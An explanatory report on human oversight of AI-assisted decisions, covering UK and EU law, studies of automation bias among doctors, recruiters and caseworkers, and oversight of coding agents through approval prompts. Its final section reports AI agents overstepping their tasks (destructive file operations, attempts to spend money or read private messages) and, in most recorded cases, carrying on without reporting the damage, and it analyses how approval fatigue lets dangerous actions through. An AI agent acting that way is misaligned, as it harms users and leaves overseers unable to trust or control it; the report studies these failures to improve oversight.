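Britain has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new articles that generally permit significant automated decisions, but set tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. As safeguards, Article 22C has since 5 February 2026 required organisations to tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

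Samiul Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI still shaped the outcome. Article 22C therefore lets someone demand a human review if a machine alone turned them down, but not if an official did so on a machine's advice. In the second case, they still have their ordinary rights of appeal and of access to their data.

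For public authorities, Huq argues that an older common-law rule can fill the gap. It comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council had dropped a plan to turn its grammar schools into comprehensives, so it had to select pupils for the grammar schools before the new school year. Teachers were threatening not to co-operate, so the education secretary doubted that the council had time and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew of the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could manage without them.

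Huq would apply the same duty to an official who relies on AI. Where a system materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The more the authority relies on the system, the more it should know about it. An authority that bought a risk-scoring tool and never asked how often it was wrong could then lose in court, even if a conscientious official had signed every decision.

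Judges apply the Tameside duty lightly. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that the choice of what inquiries to make belongs mainly to the authority, and that judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and has suggested closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, because facts about a system's reliability become central to a rational decision once an authority relies on it substantially.

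Huq's optimism has some support. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* describes the Tameside duty as a routine ground of challenge that has succeeded in cases on planning, homelessness, asylum housing and tax, with courts varying their scrutiny by context. But Tameside itself did not involve AI, and judges would have to accept the argument that the duty extends to the reliability of software. The duty would also not help people turned down by a private bank or employer, and claimants have to know that a system was involved before they can go to court over it.

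The Universal Credit advances model would be a hard case. The officials who decide on flagged requests do not know that a model selected those requests, so they cannot inquire into it, and the duty would have to rest on the department as a whole. The department did assess the model's fairness, but the assessment judged accuracy by the officials' own refusals, and a court would have to decide whether a reasonable authority could be satisfied with that. The department could also argue that the model only selects whom officials review and does not recommend a refusal.

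### Whether anyone can enforce awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14's duty about automation bias is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found almost nothing in its legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose this one. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, and merely put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. They argue that providers should also have to check that their warnings work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

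To punish a breach, a regulator would have to prove that the reviewer was unaware of automation bias, or that the bias had occurred. One bad decision rarely proves either, since a reviewer may accept a wrong output for many reasons. A regulator could re-create the working conditions in an experiment, but that would be slow and expensive, and there is no standard test. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony about the conditions of review is the practical answer for now. An expert might look at what the reviewers had been told about automation bias, or use time stamps to find approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the file.

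Identifying automation bias requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider defines its hiring system as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold. The employer's reviewer may still think the result fair, since the groups differ by only one person, and EU discrimination law does not bind the reviewer to that threshold. If the reviewer accepts the list, it is unclear whether that is automation bias or a defensible judgement.

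These difficulties are most serious when a court looks back at a single decision. They are smaller for an organisation that regularly tests its reviewers with planted cases, though the Act does not expressly require such tests.

A second complaint is that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or to only one of the right ones. Only Article 14, which binds providers, mentions automation bias. Psychologists trace this bias partly to screen design, which the provider controls, but also to workload, tiredness, training and whether reviewers have to answer for their decisions. The deployer controls most of these other factors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest what they call a plausible reading of the two articles together, in which the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 would include help against automation bias.

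Corrêa and colleagues find the same mismatch in the choice of safeguards. The provider chooses most of them before the sale, without knowing who will use the system or on whom, and the Act does not require providers and deployers to work together at that stage. Providers must gather information from deployers through monitoring after the sale, but by then the first applicants have already received their decisions. Corrêa and colleagues want providers and deployers to agree on oversight before the system is first used.

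Naming only one bias also creates a one-sided incentive. People sometimes distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than they are, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, but the Act includes no matching duty to warn about it. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a cautious provider might therefore design its product to encourage overrides. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to machine ones for the sake of human autonomy. That choice is coherent, but it can lead to more errors overall, because reviewers of an accurate system can easily override more correct outputs than wrong ones.

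### Cover for the system and blame for the reviewer

Other critics doubt that better drafting would help. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made by machines alone, as GDPR Article 22 does. Others required that officials keep the discretion to override an algorithm, or tried to make their involvement meaningful through training and explanations, much as Article 14 does. Green argued that all of them assume people can reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption.

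Green's second and more damaging objection is that requiring human reviewers helps shield flawed systems from criticism. If reviewers were merely ineffective, the requirement would do little harm beyond wasting money. But an agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, and so avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can both blame the reviewer.

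Madeleine Elish had described that last step in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that human operators can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Early accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes, even though the people nominally in control had limited control over what the system did. Elish drew attention to the confusing instruments and, for the pilots, to years of automation that had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

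The Uber crash in Tempe shows how the law can produce the same result. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, relied on the safety driver to step in, and had not designed the system to alert her. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, but she alone faced criminal charges for a failure that her employer had contributed to.

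Corrêa and colleagues see accountability as a reason for oversight. A machine cannot pay compensation or be deterred by the threat of having to, so the law needs people or organisations who can. This conflicts with Elish's argument only if the liability falls on the reviewer. The AI Act avoids the worst of this by fining providers and deployers, but it doesn't prevent an employer from dismissing a reviewer for missing an error, or a prosecutor from charging one under other laws. Corrêa and colleagues call appointed reviewers "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain" and argue that the deployer should define and test a reviewer's tasks before assigning them. Companies may also push liability along the chain, a practice that Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised.

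Corrêa and colleagues also defend human review for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. A teacher who sees a pupil's marks fall can ask why, learn that the pupil is caring for siblings at home, and extend a deadline. No improvement in a grading system's accuracy would make up for losing that conversation. This is a good argument for reviewers who meet the people concerned and have time to listen, but a much weaker one for reviewers who see only a score and a button.

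### Testing oversight before deployment

Green proposed reversing the burden of proof rather than removing people from decisions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision in question and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Green calls this institutional oversight. Under such a rule, the DWP would have had to publish evidence about its officials' performance before it scored the first request for an advance.

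The proposal would delay useful systems along with bad ones, and it would require evidence about AI-assisted decisions that agencies rarely have about unassisted ones. A fair test would therefore compare officials alone, the system alone, and the two together. If officials alone performed worst, that result would support using the system.

Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 is worth saving, but they too suggest that the ideal might be to test each oversight scheme for automation bias. They expect lawmakers and standards bodies to object to the cost, so their fallback is a checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. They also want the technical standards that will add detail to the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty changes with the evidence.

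*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why ordinary product testing is not enough to check compliance. Inspectors can test a stop button, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that reviewers understand the system and remain aware of their own bias, which depends on the people and the workplace as much as on the product. A checklist is cheap but may miss what matters, while an experiment with real reviewers is more informative but expensive and specific to one setting. The problem extends beyond Europe, since Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less detailed requirements.

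The provider can test its product with hired volunteers, but only the deployer can test it with its own staff and caseload. A workable trial would probably need both. Before launch, the deployer could give its reviewers a normal day's work with planted cases and compare their results with the break-even point for that system. A team that passed this trial could fail a second one after an update, even if its work had not got worse, because a more accurate system requires better reviewers.

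The Act does not spell out such a trial for deployers. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says how to comply with the duty or who exactly the reviewer should be. That is a little unfair, since Article 26 lists the qualities a reviewer needs, and Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14. But Article 14, including its list of five abilities, does not specify how many errors a competent reviewer should catch.

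## How often human reviewers catch errors

In most experiments where corrections can be counted, reviewers correct fewer than half of an AI system's mistakes and overturn some of its correct answers. They do better when they know the work well and can look up facts the system missed, as some child welfare workers in Pennsylvania did.

### Hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by European Commission researchers, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or, as borrowers, decided how much of a loan to repay.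 The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well, though only a few euros were at stake.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured Germans and, more strongly, men. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either system every time.

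Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one.

The advice still changed whom participants chose. Participants who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, participants still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

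Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The label fits how rarely participants took the advice, but if they had ignored the generic AI entirely, they would have kept favouring women. Reviewers can reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many applications.

Thirteen of the participants later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*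 (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

A Danish field study was more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of CVs for people to contact. Since 2023 they have been able to look first at a list of 100 candidates recommended by an AI system. Kaya and Bogers divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The ratio would have been 0.70 if Jobindex had contacted the people at the top of the AI's list. It was 0.81 when recruiters searched without the list, and 0.85 when they looked at the list and then searched for more people.

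The recruiters chose when to look at the list, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may partly reflect differences between the vacancies. The evidence that they corrected the AI is stronger. When they used the list, the ratio was 0.71 for the candidates at the top of it and 0.79 for those they picked from it.

Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, whereas the Commission's participants saw each applicant's gender and nationality and could act on their preferences. Jobindex's recruiters could also add their own candidates instead of choosing between two. But the ratio does not measure whether they found the best people, and Jobindex does not know who was hired.

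### Doctors with right and wrong advice

Medical trials measure error-catching more directly, because researchers can plant mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

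Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice containing errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three cases, scores on those fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who actually read a wrong recommendation may have been even larger.

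The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Another simulation, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is. Among its 223 health professionals, correct advice greatly improved accuracy, and incorrect advice lowered it significantly below the baseline.

Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers,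 the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These experiments included far more errors than a doctor would usually see from a good system. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) relied on the errors that a system made by itself. The researchers built the system, called CORA, to answer dermatology questions and cite its sources. They asked 46 doctors to answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

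Doctors resisted CORA's errors much more often when none of its sources seemed to support its answer. When a doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether the sources supported CORA, so a confusing question could have caused both the misjudgement and the change of mind. When CORA was right, 77% of mistaken doctors adopted its answer if at least one source seemed to support it, compared with 34% if none did.

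CORA clearly helped the doctors. But the published counts imply that CORA's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the doctors who reviewed them were right in 608 (82.6%), so the doctors introduced more errors than they removed.

An older trial had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), some of the 50 doctors had access to GPT-4. They scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4, which makes it even harder for a reviewer to improve on the system's answers.

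Evidence from real consultations is thinner. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. Doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote almost the same notes as doctors who didn't. This is some evidence that they weren't copying, but it doesn't show whether they noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

### Child welfare workers

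The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors at work comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide. The county later discovered that the fault had given the model wrong inputs, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared staff decisions with the scores staff should have seen.

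Reports with the highest risk had a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. They investigated 66% of all reports with the label, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes suggest that they chose well, since over half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases in that range.

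Still, staff investigated most of the families the system had wrongly labelled. Many of the scoring errors were small. An "error" in this study also means a score that differs from the one the model should have produced, but even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a family.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the county's records was a key reason the staff succeeded. The records still showed a family's history correctly when the model had received a zero. The staff had learned to read those records before the tool existed, so it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

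In Douglas County, Colorado, caseworkers gave a similar score very little attention. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score, and told those teams to look at it only after an initial discussion and assessment. Eiermann and colleagues found just two cases in which the score changed the decision, and no statistical association between scores and decisions.

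The caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle of the range. One said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that the model gave too much weight to a family's past. Some of their reasons were sound, since the model's inputs did not include the current report. Others were mistaken because the caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, and the model did not use those records.

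The study did not track the children's outcomes, so it can't show whether the caseworkers should have relied on the model more. Even a child with the maximum score of 20 had only a 35% chance of being removed from the home within two years, so a team that chose not to investigate such a report was not necessarily wrong.

### What an override rate can show

Spanish police seem to defer much more. A 2014 study found that they left the scores of VioGén, the domestic violence algorithm, unchanged 95% of the time, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas concluded that officers were delegating their judgement to the system, and cited another researcher's suggestion that they question it less when busy. But Eticas had no access to the system's data and could not check how many of the unchanged scores were wrong.

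A low override rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping, but together with the system's error rate, it sets an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers could have corrected. If 20% of VioGén's scores were wrong and officers changed 5% of all scores, they corrected at most a quarter of the errors.

A high override rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of cases, and two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The table compares this study with the dermatology study, using figures calculated from the published results.

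| | Reviewers right when the AI was wrong | Reviewers wrong when the AI was right | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues (car prices) | 39% | 28% | 75% | 64% |
| Chanda and colleagues (dermatology) | 34% | 10% | 87.5% | 83% |

Neither group met the break-even rule, which requires reviewers of a more accurate system to be more selective. The doctors left right answers alone much more often than the car buyers did. But because their system was more accurate, they needed a ratio of 7 between the first two columns, and they reached about 3.

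To prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, an organisation needs evidence of errors that the reviewers could have caught but missed. The most direct way to get it is to plant known errors in the cases they review. In live work, someone has to withdraw each planted case before it affects anyone. The planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, because reviewers who find a mistake in every second case may become unusually alert.

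Outcome data come from real cases, but they are late and incomplete. Allegheny County learned whether a family needed services only if staff had investigated the report. In Spain, the police response can change the outcome. If officers protect a woman because her risk score is high and her former partner stays away, a correct warning may look like a false alarm.

Time per case is the easiest evidence to collect. Very short times can expose rubber-stamping, but longer ones prove little. The Douglas County teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, but they spent more than 10 of those on the family's records, the report itself and their first discussion. Someone reading a time log could tell that the teams had considered the family carefully, but not whether they had considered the score.

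### Changes that help

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice protects their judgement from its influence, but can also make them stubborn, as it may have done in Douglas County. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found both effects in data from ten earlier experiments on medical diagnosis, deepfakes, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they rejected wrong advice 80% of the time but adopted correct advice only 34% of the time.

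Berger and colleagues propose that the first reviewer judge each case without seeing the AI's advice. If the reviewer and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In their simulation, which used over 41,000 decisions from the earlier experiments, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It was more accurate in all ten datasets, though by only 0.2 points in one. The gain was about 8 points when the first reviewer was among the weakest and about 2 when they were among the best.

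However, this method is worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than people who saw the advice, because the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases and the second person usually confirmed its answer. The method is worth considering for an organisation that mainly wants more correct decisions, but one that fears a particular harmful error, such as a missed cancer, might be better off without it. The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it did worse than AI advice with explanations in a task where people were barely better than chance.

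Warnings about specific cases can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Each rating was an average from three other language models, so the doctors in effect had a second opinion from AI. The light could wrongly turn green if all the models made the same mistake.

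Explanations have worked less well. Mishra and colleagues gave some participants the AI's reasons together with its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the advice alone to 66.9%, but mainly because people agreed with the AI more often. They overrode 35% of wrong advice, down from 44%, though this fall could be due to chance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasoning from the AI significantly increased reliance on its wrong suggestions, while highlighting parts of the text made no clear difference.

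It is unclear how much training in AI helps. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and wrong advice still misled them, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so the effect of the training is unknown. Training in the work itself has better support. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, found that the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among radiology residents at the higher of two training levels. The simulation included only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

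### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle know the right answer, and algorithm aversion in predictions about what people will do. The newer studies broadly fit this pattern. Doctors often deferred to wrong diagnoses, while the Commission's participants and the Douglas County caseworkers resisted predictions about borrowers, workers and families. A caseworker who has met many families may feel entitled to disagree with a forecast about one of them, and no one can immediately prove the caseworker wrong.

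Reviewers also differ in what they can check. Allegheny's staff could open records that contradicted the score, and Jobindex's recruiters could search for people the AI had left out. The participants who judged car prices had only the photographs and specifications the AI had used. Expertise similarly helps, because an experienced radiologist can get more from the same image. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify.

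More time may help busy reviewers, but it is not enough. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, about as long as the Douglas County teams took, but reacted to the AI differently. The doctors worked individually and could read the AI's recommendation before forming a view, whereas the caseworkers had already discussed the case as a group.

Incentives also differ. Mishra and colleagues paid participants the same amount whether or not they were right. A child welfare worker who dismisses a serious report may have to live with the consequences, which could explain why high scores prompted both of the changed decisions in Douglas County. In one meeting there, staff worried that a supervisor would reverse their decision "because of the score". The bankers and recruiters in the Commission's interviews put their employer's interests first, so they might correct errors that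 cost the company money more readily than errors that are unfair to applicants.

Trials can also produce different results because their participants are at different stages of getting used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. Over time, reviewers may grow complacent, tire of false alarms, learn when to trust the system or lose the skill to work without it. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving people the system at different times and later taking it away from some of them. Researchers could then compare long-time users with people seeing the system's advice for the first time, and test whether former users make worse decisions than colleagues who never had it.

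## Overseeing AI agents that act on their own

A doctor who reviews a diagnosis judges one output, and nothing happens to the patient until the doctor decides. An AI agent, by contrast, takes a series of actions, many of which take effect immediately. If an agent in a welfare office writes to a claimant's landlord, as in the earlier example, the landlord learns that the tenant claims benefits, whatever an official later decides about the payment.

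Most of the evidence about overseeing agents comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a person's own computer. An agent can run hundreds of commands in one session, faster than anyone could read them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files or having flaws that could lead to misuse. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A user who relies on the agent to report a problem may therefore find out too late. These figures can't show how often agents cause damage, because people are more likely to post about a wiped disk than about a session that went well.

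Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person overseeing an agent is usually also the person who wants its work done. An official who reviews a flagged benefit request gains nothing by approving it, but an agent's user has to approve each step to get the result. This incentive can compromise the reviewer's intentions, which are one of the four conditions for effective oversight.

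### Approval prompts

The usual safeguard is an approval prompt. When the agent proposes an action, the software pauses until the user approves or refuses it. Some products require approval for every action, and others only for certain kinds. Many also let the user choose not to be asked again.

An approval prompt lets users block an action before it runs, but often gives them little information on which to decide. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of their 290 reports, and in 31 of those the prompt was uninformative. Prompts typically show a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script is one short, familiar line, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Longer commands can be just as hard to understand. When a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in one file, the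 prompt showed a dense script that many people would struggle to read.

The other failing is that there are too many prompts. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent's actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. Users call this "YOLO mode", short for "you only live once". People who leave the prompts on may develop approval fatigue, a loss of attention from being asked to approve many actions.

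According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve requests without reading them, since most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may do so because they dislike the design rather than because the plan is dangerous, but they evidently do read the plans.

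People describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One practitioner interviewed for the study said that reading everything would defeat the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

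### Attention as a limited budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of approval fatigue. A guard, meaning software that screens an agent's actions, gives each action *a* a risk score s(a) from 0 to 100. If the score is below a threshold θ, the action runs. Otherwise the guard asks the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action, and it depends on ℓ, the number of requests the reviewer has already handled:

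r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The share stopped then falls to 60% by the 45th request and 20% by the 65th, where it stays because Turan sets 20% as the minimum.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never asked about it or because a tired reviewer approved it. If D is the number of dangerous actions and A(θ) is the number the guard lets run, then

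share getting through = [A(θ) + Σ(1 − r(ℓ))] / D

where the sum covers the dangerous actions that the guard did refer, each at its place in the queue. Lowering the threshold reduces A(θ) but lengthens the queue.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, chosen to be hard to judge, and labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy was to request approval for 64% of the actions, which still let through 42% of the dangerous ones. When the guard requested approval for every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The extra requests were disproportionately for harmless actions, and each one pushed later dangerous actions further back in the queue, where the reviewer was less likely to stop them.

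This result depends on the guard's ability to tell harmless actions from dangerous ones. If it scored actions at random, asking the reviewer about everything would be better under the same equations, because even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five. The line between safe and dangerous actions is also not always clear. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. As a pragmatic reviewer it labelled 87 safe, and as a cautious one only 45.

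Turan simulated the reviewer and says that the result follows from assuming that people tire. The closest measurement comes from Anthropic, which had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

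The decline fits Turan's model, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may simply have been those who clicked faster. The starting point does not fit, because the simulated reviewer begins at 100%, whereas the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before they had much time to tire. Fewer prompts would therefore solve only a small part of the problem, unless people look harder at prompts when they are rare. The testers also had less reason to be careful than they would with their own code.

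Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their judgement would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. In August 2026 the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

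Anthropic was defending its own product decision, and the comparison gives the check's hit rate but not its false-alarm rate. The company also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

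### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also save attention by deciding in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond those tasks, such as attempts to buy a $25 lounge pass and to read private messages.

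One group approved or refused every action. A second group had help from an AI model, which let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the group. The third group first wrote four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule allowed the agent to act freely, required it to ask first or banned the action.

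| | Participants | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step approval | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each step (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, but later recruited more people only for the rules group. Among the 94 randomly assigned people, the gap was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), so it did not come from the later recruits, though only 16 of the 94 wrote rules. The gap between written rules and automated review was smaller and could be due to chance after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

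The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach without affecting any necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants didn't know what would come up, so keeping the decision open was reasonable.

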